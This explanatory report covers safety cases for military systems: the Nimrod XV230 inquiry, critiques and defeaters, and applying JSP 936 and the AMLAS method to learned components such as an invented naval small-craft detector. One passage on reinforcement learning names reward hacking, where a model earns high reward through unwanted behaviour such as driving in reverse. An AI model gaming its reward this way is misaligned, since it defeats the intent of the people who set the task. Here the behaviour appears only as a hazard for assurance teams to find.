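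Counter-evidence is evidence that could refute a safety claim. It can come from accidents, incidents, failed tests, or a change in the environment. Under 00-056, contractors must do engineering work that can detect it. A test that a bad system would also pass is therefore of little use. If the technicians had only removed the winch guard with the motor already off, their 50 recorded successes would not have shown whether the switch worked.

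Counter-evidence is harder to recognise in systems that often behave unexpectedly. In a note on autonomous systems, the ministry advises contractors to analyse each unexpected behaviour and decide whether it is part of the design or unsafe. An autonomous vehicle that stops for no visible reason might have detected an obstacle, or it might have a fault that will one day make it stop in front of a lorry.

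### Why diverse evidence can be stronger

The ministry requires diverse evidence so that an error in one piece does not compromise the whole argument. A simple calculation shows why this can work better than repeating a good test. Suppose the winch switch is faulty, and a bench test misses the fault 10% of the time. Suppose there is also a 5% chance that the test bench itself has a defect that makes every switch pass. The chance that the faulty switch passes *n* tests on that bench is

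0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1ⁿ

The probability that a faulty switch passes every test on the bench is 14.5% for one test, 6.0% for two and 5.1% for three. It never falls below 5%, because repeating the test cannot reveal a defect in the bench. Suppose the engineers instead run one test on the bench and one on the ship, using different equipment with the same error rates. If the errors are independent, the faulty switch passes both tests with a probability of 0.145 × 0.145, or about 2.1%, which is lower than for any number of repeated bench tests.

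This advantage depends on the quality of the extra evidence. If the engineers replaced the test on the ship with a quick look at the wiring diagram, which would miss 60% of such faults, the faulty switch would go undetected with a probability of 0.145 × 0.6, or 8.7%. A second bench test would have been better. The errors must also be independent. If the bench test, the test on the ship and the wiring diagram all came from engineers who believed that the drum could not turn without the motor, none would reveal the danger from the lifeboat's weight.

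### The Nimrod accident

The best-known failure of a British military safety case concerns Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230, which caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. *Nimrod Review*, an online summary of the accident, reports that an RAF Board of Inquiry found the most probable cause was fuel that escaped during refuelling and ignited on an exposed part of a hot duct.

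The Nimrod fleet, which included XV230, had a safety case. Regulations introduced in September 2002 required one for military aircraft. According to an extract from the later inquiry in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems, a defence manufacturer, and the ministry's Nimrod project team wrote the Nimrod safety case between 2001 and 2005. BAE Systems did the first two phases and the project team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

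Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, led an independent inquiry into the accident and concluded in *The Nimrod Review*, published in October 2009, that it was avoidable. In a passage reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, he called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and said it was riddled with errors and missed the key dangers. He held BAE Systems substantially responsible for the safety case's failure and QinetiQ partly responsible.

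Haddon-Cave traced much of the failure to a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, which reduced the safety case to paperwork (Bruxelles2, 2009). Thirty years of flying is a lot of direct evidence, but the aircraft had changed during that time. British Aerospace, which later became part of BAE Systems, added a cooling system in about 1979 and permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. Flights before 1989 were therefore poor evidence about the danger of refuelling with that equipment.

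The authors also had evidence against the safety case while they were still working on it. In November 2004 a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave wrote that this should have been a "wake up call".

News Sniffer's *RAF Nimrod air crash investigation delivers devastating verdict*, an archived press report, quotes Haddon-Cave's finding that BAE Systems rushed its work on the safety case and cut corners. He also found that in 2004 the company gave ministry officials and QinetiQ a misleading impression of how it had assessed the hot-air piping. The three organisations that took part in the safety case did not give the ministry three independent opinions, because they shared an assumption about the aircraft and two of them relied on what the third told them.

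The government accepted that it had to change how it managed airworthiness. In December 2009 the Defence Secretary, Bob Ainsworth, told the House of Commons about his plans, which included a new military aviation authority and changes to the ministry's relationship with industry (UK Parliament, *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement*, 2009). The system of duty holders also followed from the inquiry.

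Haddon-Cave recommended changing safety cases rather than abolishing them. *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, an article by the safety consultancy Risktec, describes his proposal to replace them with "Risk Cases" that would be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and light on documents. His proposal suggests that he thought the idea was sound but people had carried it out badly. The ministry kept the name "safety case".

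### The objection from confirmation bias

Other critics think that the idea of a safety case is itself part of the problem. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the best-known version of this objection in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). People who set out to show that something is true tend to look for support and to interpret ambiguous findings in its favour, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Engineers who write a safety case start from the conclusion that the system is safe and have to argue for it. They often work for the company that wants to sell the system, which makes the bias worse.

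Confirmation bias can also affect reviewers. A reviewer who reads a well-organised argument about guards and switches will probably check the guards and switches. A hazard the authors never considered leaves no visible gap in the document, so the reviewer has to think of it independently. Leveson's remedy is to have engineers look for ways a system could be unsafe.

Leveson also developed a method for doing this, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), in which analysts look for actions that would be unsafe in some circumstances. For the winch, they might find that releasing the brake is dangerous while somebody is clearing a stuck rope, which is the hazard that the argument about the motor did not cover. The ministry lets contractors use STPA under 00-056, so a team can use it to look for hazards and then report the results in a safety case.

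The Nimrod safety case fits Leveson's objection well, since the people who wrote it already believed the aircraft was safe. But it doesn't show that safety cases cause this bias. The belief came from 30 years of flying, and people who held it could have hurried through a checklist just as easily. The question is whether a safety case makes such a belief easier or harder to challenge than the alternatives do. A checklist leaves less room for persuasive writing, but it omits any hazard that nobody foresaw when it was written. Critics of a safety case can see which assumptions to challenge, even when the argument is one-sided. This seems a real advantage, provided that somebody competent challenges them.

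One reply to Leveson is therefore to require independent challenge. In its guidance on safety case reports, the Ministry of Defence recommends including evidence that somebody has challenged the justification and searched for counter-evidence. DCOP 109 requires experts who are independent of the designers to evaluate software in weapons, and these experts should be able to inspect anything the supplier cites as evidence. QinetiQ's role in the Nimrod case shows that appointing an independent adviser is not enough. The adviser also needs accurate information, enough time, and the willingness to withhold approval.

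### Defeaters and confidence

Another reply is to put the doubts into the safety case itself. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), of the London consultancy Adelard, took this approach in a set of templates that they wrote for the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. The templates are for autonomous systems with machine learning components. They cover safety requirements, hazard analysis, a monitor that watches the system, a learned sensor, and later changes to the system. (AMLAS, the University of York's method for learned components, has argument patterns of its own.)

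The templates divide an argument into five kinds of small steps: splitting a claim into parts, replacing it with a claim about something equivalent, defining it more precisely, calculating it, or supporting it directly with evidence. Each step needs a "side claim" that explains why the step is valid. In the winch argument, one step moves from "the switch cuts the motor" to "the drum stops". Its side claim would be that the drum turns only under power from the motor. Writing this out prompts readers to ask what else could turn the drum.

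The team then looks for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might not hold. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the claim is false, such as a report that a sailor got a finger through the guard. An undercutting defeater gives a reason to doubt the claim without showing that it is false. For example, the inspector may have measured the guard on a new ship, and the gaps might widen as the metal bends. The team can check this by measuring guards that have been at sea for five years. If it finds a 20-millimetre gap, it has a rebutting defeater and must change the guard. Bloomfield and colleagues also list more general sources of doubt, including untreated hazards, personal bias and inadequate test coverage. They suggest writing a counter-case, a separate argument that the claim is false, which comes close to what Leveson wants.

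Some doubts remain after the team has done its best, and a confidence argument deals with how much they matter. Suppose that a statistical test leaves a 5% chance that a claim is false if the test's assumptions hold, and that the engineers see a 10% chance that the assumptions are wrong. The total chance that the claim is false is then at most

0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15

so their confidence should be at least 85%, but they cannot honestly report 95%. The arithmetic is easy, but the 10% is a judgement, and other engineers might have put it at 2% or 40%. Bloomfield and colleagues describe such calculations as a research topic and expect many teams to use words such as "adequate" instead. Their caution is justified. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed proposed methods in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2017) and showed that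 they can give implausible results.

Defeaters do not remove confirmation bias either. A team that believes its system is safe can write down weak objections, answer them all, and feel more confident. Outsiders are more likely to raise objections that the team finds awkward. Adelard held two workshops on defeaters with people from the ministry and the laboratory and outside experts from the United States and Germany. The workshops helped refine the templates but did not test whether teams that use them find more hazards.

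### Whether safety cases make systems safer

There is little direct evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. Serious accidents are so rare that it is difficult to compare accident rates with and without safety cases. Suppose an aircraft fleet averages one fatal accident every 100 years without a safety case, and a safety case would halve that rate. Researchers would need to follow about 100 fleets with safety cases and 100 without for 24 years before the expected difference in accidents reached twice its standard deviation. They would expect 12 accidents in the group with safety cases and 24 in the group without. Even then, organisations that write safety cases probably differ in other ways, such as how much they spend on maintenance.

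Accident inquiries provide detailed evidence, but mostly about failures. If someone writing a safety case finds an exposed duct and so prevents a fire, no inquiry follows. The Nimrod accident therefore shows that a safety case can fail badly, but not how often safety cases fail or how many accidents they prevent.

Researchers have also studied how people write safety cases and what they think of them. Adelard derived its five kinds of step from an analysis of real cases, which suggests that the steps match how engineers argue, but not that the arguments are correct. *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (2017), written for NASA by David Rinehart, John Knight and Jonathan Rowanhill, draws on more than 50 sources and interviews with nearly a dozen practitioners. It describes seven benefits that people claim for such cases and gives the evidence for and against each. The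 interviews can show why practitioners value the method, but people who have spent years writing safety cases have an interest in believing that they work.

The argument for requiring safety cases rests mainly on reasoning and professional experience. Somebody has to decide whether a new military system is safe enough to use, and a written safety case lets other people check that decision. This makes safety cases worth writing, but the mere fact that a system has one is a weak reason to trust it.

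## Turning safety requirements into an argument about a learned model

Machine learning breaks the chain of requirements between a system and its code, so developers need other evidence to fill the gap.

### Two-way traceability

Imagine an uncrewed naval patrol vessel, 12 metres long, that works in busy coastal waters. Its radar sometimes misses kayaks and inflatable dinghies, so it also carries an electro-optic detector. This consists of a camera, which works with visible or infrared light, and a neural network that marks small craft in each image. Conventional code uses the marks to work out where each craft is heading and steers the vessel clear. The steering code in this invented example is easy to trace:

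| Level | Steering code |
|---|---|
| System requirement | The vessel shall pass at least 100 metres from any small craft it has detected. |
| High-level software requirement | If the vessel is on course to pass closer than 100 metres, the software shall command a turn. |
| Low-level software requirement | Twice a second, the software shall calculate the closest distance from the craft's relative position and velocity, using a stated formula. |
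| Code | A function of about 30 lines that applies the formula |
| Test | A craft 600 metres ahead, on course to pass at 40 metres, must trigger a turn. |

Engineers follow this chain in both directions. They check that every requirement leads to code and a test, which reveals anything the programmers forgot. They also check that every piece of code serves a requirement. A function left over from an earlier version might still move the rudder, and an engineer could find it this way because it serves no requirement.

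### Where the chain breaks

The detector has a system requirement (the vessel must not run down small craft) and a high-level requirement (mark every small craft within 600 metres). The next level should specify how to tell a kayak from the dark side of a wave, but nobody knows how to write that down. Engineers also lose the link from the code back up to the requirements. If the network misses grey boats, no particular line of code is responsible, so checking each line against the requirements will not reveal the fault.

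The UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 recommends that engineers trace requirements as they would for ordinary software wherever they can break them down in the usual way. In the detector, this applies to the code that resizes images and formats the output. For behaviour that comes from training, JSP 936 relies on the demonstration described in paragraph 144 that the training algorithm and data requirements together meet the intent of the high-level requirement.

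Data requirements therefore largely take the place of low-level requirements. The team cannot specify how to recognise a kayak, but it can specify that the training images include kayaks seen end-on, at 600 metres, in choppy water. This is a weaker link than a low-level requirement, because a programmer who follows a low-level requirement writes code that carries it out, whereas training on end-on kayaks only makes the network more likely to mark them. People can also disagree about what "intent" means, and the ministry does not specify what counts as demonstrating it.

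Under paragraph 145, high-level requirements must describe the operating context, including the distributions of the training and test data. If kayaks make up 5% of the traffic in the vessel's waters, the team must record this and decide what share of the images should show them. The UK Ministry of Defence also recommends that teams plan for gaps in the data and state how they will check each requirement. The architecture must protect against the failures identified in the hazard analysis, but this protection can come from elsewhere in the system. Teams must also justify any outside software library they use to develop the algorithm, and check its output.

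A team that does all this may still have too much doubt. The UK Ministry of Defence uses the term "assurance risk" for risk that comes from the assurance process, for example because requirements are imprecise or hard to trace. This risk will be too great in some applications, and teams must not adopt AI in those.

### Why code coverage is a poor guide

Engineers also measure code coverage, which is how much of a program their tests have run. The steering code, for example, might have a separate branch for craft that approach from behind. The coverage report shows whether any test has run that branch.

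A neural network has few such branches. Its code repeats the same multiplications and additions for every image, and a good network differs from a useless one in its weights. One photograph of an empty sea would run nearly every line, even if the weights were random, so the team could report almost complete coverage without testing the detector on a single boat.

Researchers have proposed measuring neuron coverage instead, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test activates. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepXplore, a tool that alters images to make similar driving networks disagree and to raise neuron coverage. But a single neuron seldom corresponds to a requirement. Combinations of neurons matter more, and 1,000 neurons that can each be on or off have 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, combinations, although many of these may never occur.

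The UK Ministry of Defence still lists structural coverage of the model among the metrics teams could offer, alongside coverage of the requirements and the ODD. For the detector, coverage of the ODD is much more useful because it would show, for example, if nobody had tested the network with the sun low on the horizon.

### Finding the hazards

Requirements for the detector should start from what could go wrong. The UK Ministry of Defence requires a hazard analysis for the use of AI, covering security hazards as well as safety. For machine learning, the analysis should also cover failures in the data. For example, if the people labelling the training images overlook kayaks half hidden by waves, training will penalise the network whenever it marks one correctly.

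In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), an established technique, analysts apply guide words such as "no", "late" and "other than" to each function. For the detector, "no" could mean that it misses a craft entirely, "late" that it marks a craft only when it is too close to avoid, and "other than" that it marks a wave as a craft. Analysts can then draw a fault tree, a diagram that works back from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

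*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) applies both techniques to a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects offshore structures, and uses them to discuss a numerical safety target for the whole system. In this example, wind farm owners care most about their turbines, while inspection companies also care about the vehicle. Analysts who consult only one group could miss hazards that matter to the other.

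The patrol vessel has two main hazards. It could run down a craft that the detector missed, or swerve into another boat's path to avoid a craft that isn't there. Borg and colleagues found a similar pair in an emergency braking system for cars. A driver can still brake if the software misses a pedestrian, but cannot counteract sudden braking for no reason. The patrol vessel has no driver, so neither error is easy to correct unless a remote operator is watching closely.

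The analysis may also find hazards that the detector's developers cannot remove, such as salt drying on the lens, which could gradually obscure the camera's view. The UK Ministry of Defence requires teams to pass new hazards from AI back to the engineers responsible for the whole system, who must turn them into further requirements. Here they might require a lens washer and a speed limit for when the view is poor.

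### The six stages of AMLAS

The ministry does not prescribe a way to make the demonstration in paragraph 144. One method is the University of York's AMLAS. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) divides it into six stages and provides an argument pattern for each, a template that the team fills in with details of its own system. The method fits JSP 936 well, partly because both draw on a 2021 survey of machine learning assurance by Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson.

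| Stage | Activity | Main records | Claim they support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Describe the component, the system and its environment, and give the component its safety requirements | The descriptions and the allocated requirements | The component meets its safety requirements in the defined environment |
| 2. Safety requirements | Translate these into performance and robustness requirements for a model | The model's requirements and the results of validating them | The translation preserves what the original requirements were for |
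| 3. Data management | Specify, produce and validate the data | Data requirements and their justification, the data sets, a log of how the team made them, and validation results | The data are sufficient to develop and verify the model |
| 4. Model learning | Train candidate models, test them and choose one | Development log and internal test results | The development approach was sound, and the model meets its requirements on the developers' test data |
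| 5. Verification | Test the model independently, and prove some properties mathematically where possible | Verification results and a justification of the verification data | The model meets its requirements on data that played no part in its development |
| 6. Deployment | Install the model and test it within the system | Log of assumptions, check of the hardware and software, and integration test results | The component still meets its original safety requirements once installed |

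The claim in stage 1 is the top of the argument, and the other five stages support it. Teams are meant to do this work alongside development and to return to earlier stages when a later one exposes a problem.

### Setting requirements for the detector

In stage 1, the requirement should not depend on the technology, so it should make sense even if a sailor with binoculars did the job. Suppose the ministry will tolerate one collision with an undetected small craft per 100 years of operation, or 0.01 a year. A traffic survey suggests that the vessel will meet 40 small craft a year on a collision course. Radar misses one in ten of these, and half of the craft it misses get out of the way by themselves. That leaves two encounters a year in which only the detector can prevent a collision, so the largest fraction it may miss is

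0.01 / (40 × 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.005

The detector must therefore find at least 99.5% of craft in time for the vessel to turn clear. The vessel travels at 10 metres a second and a small craft might approach at 5, so they close at 15 metres a second. If the vessel needs 20 seconds to turn clear, the detector must find the craft before it is within 300 metres.

Stage 2 turns this into a requirement for the model. The camera can first pick out a dinghy at 600 metres, which leaves 20 seconds, or 40 images at two a second. The tracking code accepts a craft once the network has marked it in three of five consecutive images. The performance requirement is therefore that, in at least 99.5% of encounters, the network shall mark the craft in three of five consecutive images before it comes within 300 metres.

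The team should count encounters rather than the percentage of images in which the network marks the craft, because that percentage doesn't show whether the network meets the requirement. If errors were independent from one image to the next, a network that missed the craft in half of all images would meet it. The network would have an even chance of succeeding in each group of five images, so it would fail in all eight groups only 0.5⁸, or 0.4%, of the time. In practice, a network that misses a grey dinghy in one image will probably miss it in the next. A network that missed 1% of craft in every image and always marked the rest would be right in 99% of images but miss twice as many craft as the requirement allows.

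The robustness requirement is that the network shall meet the performance requirement separately in calm, slight and moderate seas, with and without haze, rain, glare, and spray on the lens. Each condition is assessed separately because an average can hide a serious weakness. If 2% of encounters happen in strong glare, and the network misses a fifth of the craft there but none elsewhere, it misses only 0.4% overall and would pass a requirement that applied only to the average.

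The number of tests needed to cover every combination of conditions grows quickly. Paterson and colleagues list six features for a road-sign detector, including rain, fog and damage to the sign, each with three or four levels. Together these make 1,728 combinations, although some could not occur in reality.

Their road-sign example also shows how a requirement can lose its meaning when it is turned into a performance score. The detector must find a stop sign in 95% of images taken within 80 metres of it, report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of images, and place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position. Paterson and colleagues then replace all three requirements with one score, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines results across many alert thresholds, but a car uses only one, so the score does not show how many signs the car would miss. They do require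 the team to show that a model with this score meets the three original requirements. They also warn that a single number is rarely enough to define safe performance, and following that warning seems better than following their example.

### From data to deployment

In stage 3, the team writes data requirements that should allow a model to meet the requirements from stage 2. A kayak 0.6 metres wide, seen end-on, spans fewer than five pixels at 600 metres if the camera has a 45-degree view and its images are 3,840 pixels across. The team should therefore require full-resolution images of kayaks at that distance, because photographs from a lower-resolution camera might not show them.

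Borg and colleagues use a table to link 12 requirements for the model, in rows, to 19 for the data, in columns. A cross means that the data requirement helps to meet the model requirement. This table is the closest equivalent to the missing part of the chain. An empty row can reveal a forgotten need for data, and an empty column suggests that the team is collecting images for no stated reason. Two rows in the paper are empty because Borg and colleagues did not try to meet those requirements, on processing speed and consecutive misses, through the choice of images. The crosses do not show that training worked, so the team still has to test the model.

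In stage 4, the developers train several networks and keep a log of their choices. One network might miss fewer kayaks while another causes fewer false alarms. If both meet the requirements, the developers have to decide which error matters more and record why. Borg and colleagues learned that the formula for ranking models determines which error counts more, so the whole project team should agree on the formula before anyone uses it.

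The separate team in stage 5 looks for failures. Its images need not reflect normal traffic and should include many difficult cases, such as a kayak in haze with the sun behind it. Paterson and colleagues also recommend mathematical proof where it is practical. For example, the team could try to prove that haze below a certain density does not change the network's output for any image in the verification set. The proof would cover only those images and a simplified model of haze, and current proof methods cannot handle many of the large networks used in industry.

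Stage 6 deals with differences between the laboratory and the vessel. Suppose the computer on board can process only one image a second instead of two. If the network first marks a craft at 320 metres, the third image comes two seconds later, when the craft is 290 metres away and the vessel can no longer turn clear. At two images a second, the third image would have come at 305 metres, just in time. The team has to repeat the tests on the real equipment because the vessel can become less safe even when the network's accuracy hasn't changed.

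### A short argument and its weak point

Once the blanks in the templates are full, the argument for the detector might read:

- Main claim: In the defined waters and weather, the detector finds at least 99.5% of small craft on a collision course in time for the vessel to avoid them.
  1. This figure is strict enough to meet the collision target. (Evidence: the traffic survey, radar trials and turning trials.)
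  2. The images represent the craft and conditions that the vessel will meet. (Evidence: the data requirements and the results of checking the data against them.)
  3. The network met the requirement in every listed condition on images that its developers had never had. (Evidence: the verification report.)
  4. It also did so with the vessel's own camera and computer. (Evidence: the integration trials.)

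A critic could accept all the test results and still reject the main claim, because the calculation in stage 1 treats radar and camera failures as independent. A low inflatable boat may be hard for both to detect. Suppose that radar can detect 90% of the craft in the verification images, and that the network finds all of these. Of the remaining 10%, the network misses one in 25. Its overall miss rate is 0.4%, so it passes. But the vessel depends on the camera when radar has failed, and in those encounters the network's miss rate is 4%. With two such encounters a year, the vessel would have a collision about every 12 years instead of every 100.

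The remedy is to apply the 99.5% requirement to craft that radar misses and to collect enough images of them. The team would find this problem only if somebody compared the calculation in stage 1 with the images in stage 5.

### What published applications found

The most detailed public example is SMIRK, the emergency braking system for cars. Borg and colleagues believe it was the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by people other than its authors. In a simulator, radar identifies an object that the car would hit within four seconds, and a neural network checks whether the camera image shows a pedestrian. An anomaly detector then rejects images that do not resemble the training data. The safety case needed 34 records, even though the team made the ODD as simple as it could: a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

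The independent test used 208,884 simulated images. These were the results for three of the requirements:

| Requirement | Limit | Pedestrian network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 metres | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 metres | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 metres | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |

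The network alone produced too many false detections. The anomaly detector solved this problem, but it also rejected many real pedestrians, so the number missed within 50 metres rose from 165 to 2,927. The complete system met all three limits.

The averages did not show how often the complete system missed partly hidden pedestrians. In 1,031 images with such pedestrians, it missed 22%, about three times the overall limit. Borg and colleagues recorded the problem in a log of erroneous behaviour, but the system was still judged to meet all its requirements in the independent test. It would not have met them if every group had been required to meet the limit separately.

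The figures also depend on what the team counts. The 96.1% is a share of all images within 80 metres, including those without a pedestrian. As a share of only the images with a pedestrian, the figure is 99.9%. Borg and colleagues found evaluating object detectors so unintuitive that they recommend training project teams in it. They also warn that simulated data are especially limited for negative examples, the images with no pedestrian. Their own negative examples were simple shapes such as cones and spheres, which are far less varied than the objects on a real road.

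In 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, the car detected the pedestrian promptly and started braking at the first opportunity every time. It still hit the pedestrian in two encounters, which began with the pedestrian only 15 or 20 metres away. In one, braking barely slowed the car from 16 metres a second before impact. In the other, it cut the speed from 11 metres a second to about 3.

Paterson and colleagues report applications in other fields. For an AI system that recommends treatment for sepsis, the hardest stages were scoping and safety requirements, because doctors, developers and safety engineers had to agree on what counted as unsafe treatment. For a system that supports the diagnosis of prostate cancer, deployment revealed a hazard that nobody had identified during design. The software could correctly classify a sample as cancerous but mark too little of the tissue, so the team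 had to revisit its hazard analysis. The method seems to help teams find problems, but these projects were not compared with any that didn't use it.

Naval suppliers have begun to use AMLAS for cameras like the one on the patrol vessel. *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications* (Murali, 2026), a conference presentation from Thales UK, aligns the assurance of such systems with AMLAS. Its framework becomes stricter as the system gains autonomy and people move from approving its actions to supervising them. It also includes health monitoring and watchdogs, which detect when software has stopped responding. It uses Leveson's STPA method to find hazards from malfunctions and SOTIF, a car industry standard, to find hazards from environments that do not suit the system. The conference outline gives no test results, so it is evidence that the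 industry is interested in AMLAS but not that the resulting detectors are safer.

### What AMLAS leaves open

AMLAS assumes that the system's safety requirements are correct. If the traffic survey for the patrol vessel took place in winter, and summer visitors bring the yearly average to 160 encounters instead of 40, the expected collision rate is four times the target. The team could complete all six stages perfectly without noticing the error. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that safety is a property of the whole system and recommend combining AMLAS with methods that cover it. The UK Ministry of Defence similarly advises teams to consider AI assurance in the context of the system, since some systems can tolerate occasional wrong outputs.

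AMLAS also does not specify how strong each piece of evidence must be. A team has to justify its verification data, but AMLAS sets no required number of images or level of reviewer experience. Conventional standards such as IEC 61508 use safety integrity levels, which require more evidence where more risk depends on the software. Barker, Groom and Hussain (2025) argue in *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy* that AMLAS is not yet suited to the highest of these levels.

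Barker and colleagues, who work for a safety consultancy, propose adding the levels from IEC 61508 and a 2024 technical report on AI, IEC TR 5469. Their hypothetical example, a collision avoidance system with a neural network for the camera and a radar backup, is similar to the patrol vessel. They would begin with close human control and tight operating limits, then relax these as evidence accumulates. Their proposal makes the amount of evidence depend on the risk, which AMLAS alone does not do. But somebody still has to choose a number for most of their criteria, such as how much data the team should collect.

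AMLAS is a poor fit for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The model's actions affect what it experiences, so training produces its own data. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS by replacing the data sets in stage 3 with plans for training, testing and verification. Teams using the adapted method also look for reward hacking, where a model gets a high reward through behaviour that nobody wanted. For example, a delivery vehicle might learn to drive everywhere in reverse, which could damage its load.

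Imrie and colleagues tried this on a simulated vehicle that had to reach its goal in at least 60% of missions, hit an obstacle in no more than 10%, and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. In 500 random trials it met all three requirements, reaching its goal 60.8% of the time. In 250 trials that began close to the obstacle, it reached its goal only 57.6% of the time and spent an average of 23.5 steps in unsafe zones, so they recommended returning to stage 3. The lower success rate could be due to chance, because the standard error for 250 trials is about three percentage points.

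The general trials were weaker evidence than they appeared. The requirement limited the time in unsafe zones on each mission, but Imrie and colleagues compared the average with the limit. The average was 15.5 steps, but many missions could still have spent more than 20 steps in those zones. Their published formulas also swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so taken literally they require a collision in at least 60% of missions. The results make sense only with the codes the right way round, which suggests a mistake in the write-up. Such mistakes are a danger whenever people translate a safety requirement into mathematics.

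With a large pretrained model, another company has already done much of the work in stages 3 and 4, and may not share its records. Barker and colleagues describe large language models as part of AMLAS's current focus, but Paterson and colleagues say they are mainly concerned with more traditional models, such as image classifiers.

A smaller version of this problem arises when a team adapts an existing network. Paterson and colleagues suggest that the developers of their road-sign detector could start from a network trained for an autonomous truck, because the cameras in both systems capture similar scenes. Tests can show whether the adapted network meets its requirements, but nothing links those requirements to the original training data. The UK Ministry of Defence requires suppliers who use third-party software or data to develop "compelling arguments" that these have not undermined confidence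 in the AI. For a model trained on much of the public internet, a supplier would have to base that argument mostly on tests of the finished product.

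## Data sets as safety evidence

The patrol vessel's detector learns to recognise kayaks from images in which people have drawn a box around each kayak. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019) explain in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* that such data "encode the requirements" for a model. A data set is therefore partly a specification, and a fault in it can be as dangerous as a fault in a written requirement.

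Suppose the labelling instructions exclude any object less than six pixels wide, such as a kayak seen end-on at 600 metres. The network learns to ignore distant kayaks, although the written requirement covers them. Engineers could check the requirement and the code without finding anything wrong.

The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Data Safety Guidance* (2026) treats data itself as a possible source of hazards. The club, a professional network of safety engineers, advises teams to work out how data could contribute to each hazard, write safety requirements for the data, and show that the data meet them. For the detector, one requirement might be that labellers draw a box around every craft that is at least three pixels wide.

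### The four properties

In paragraph 157 of JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence recommends demonstrating that data have four properties, which it takes from Ashmore and colleagues.

| Property | Meaning | Test for the detector | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | The data suit the intended behaviour in the ODD. | Compare each source's camera, mounting height and waters with the vessel's own. | Harbour webcams 15 metres up show boats from above. The vessel's camera sees them side-on and partly hidden by waves. |
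| Complete | The data come from across the possible inputs and reflect real distributions and features. | Tabulate craft type against sea state, light and visibility, and look for empty cells. | Every kayak image shows calm water, so the network misses kayaks in waves. |
| Balanced | The model has enough examples of each class to learn it, even if the class is rare. | Count the examples of each craft type and measure the miss rate for each. | With 50,000 yachts and 300 dinghies, a network that misses half the dinghies and no yachts still misses only 0.3% overall. |
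| Accurate | The sensor readings and labels reflect reality closely enough. | Ask a second team to label a random sample without seeing the first labels. | The boxes around dinghies include their wakes, so the network misses dinghies that are not moving. |

To judge whether a data set is complete, Ashmore and colleagues also consider inputs that arise when another part of the system fails or someone attacks the system. They treat a fly on the lens as part of normal operation and a cracked lens as a failure. A data set of images taken only through clean, intact lenses covers neither case.

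Completeness and balance can conflict. If kayaks make up 5% of real traffic, a team might raise their share of the training images to 30% so that the network learns to recognise them. If the verification images have the same mix, and the network misses 1% of kayaks and 0.2% of other craft, its overall miss rate is 0.44%, whereas in real traffic it would be 0.24%. The team should therefore report the miss rate for each type of craft separately and weight the results by real traffic before quoting an overall rate. An earlier edition of the Safety-Critical Systems Club's guidance (2025) also warns that adding rare events to training data can make a model worse in ordinary conditions.

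The club's current list has 24 properties, and it defines some terms differently from the ministry. The club considers data complete if they have "nothing missing or lost". An archive of summer photographs with every file intact would meet that definition but fail the ministry's if the vessel also sails in winter. A safety case that claims completeness should state which definition it uses.

### How often labels are wrong

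Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, checked four data sets widely used to train and test object detectors. Experts reviewed 500 or 600 images from each and found that the share of visible objects with no label was 11.1% in Cityscapes, 13.1% in COCO, 18.6% in Pascal VOC and 41.5% in KITTI. The KITTI figure includes objects in regions that its creators deliberately left unlabelled. Labels with the wrong class were much rarer, usually under 1%.

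Many of the missing objects were small, which matters for a detector that must find a kayak a few pixels wide. Penquitt and colleagues also produced their own labels, with at least 11 people judging each object, but the new labels still missed between 3.8% and 11.6% of objects. These rates may not apply to the patrol vessel, because none of the four collections is maritime or military, but they show that a team should measure its own error rate.

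Missing labels can make a verification result look too good. Suppose labellers overlook 10% of the craft in the verification recordings. The network misses 0.4% of the labelled craft but 5% of the others, because craft that are hard for people to see are often hard for the network too. The team would report a miss rate of 0.4%, which meets the limit of 0.5%. The true rate would be

0.9 × 0.4% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.86%

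In staged trials, the team can avoid this problem by putting a satellite tracker on every craft, so that recording its presence doesn't depend on anyone seeing it.

### What JSP 936 requires

The ministry's main rules for data sets are in paragraphs 156 to 163, with a rule on classified data in paragraph 168.

| Paragraph | Content | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| 156 | Defines training, test and verification data | Definition |
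| 157 | Demonstrate the four properties | Should |
| 158 | Produce separate training, test and verification data | Must |
| 158 | Draw them from relevant sources and maintain them independently | Should |
| 159 | If one collection supplies all three, check that each subset has the same characteristics as the whole | Should |
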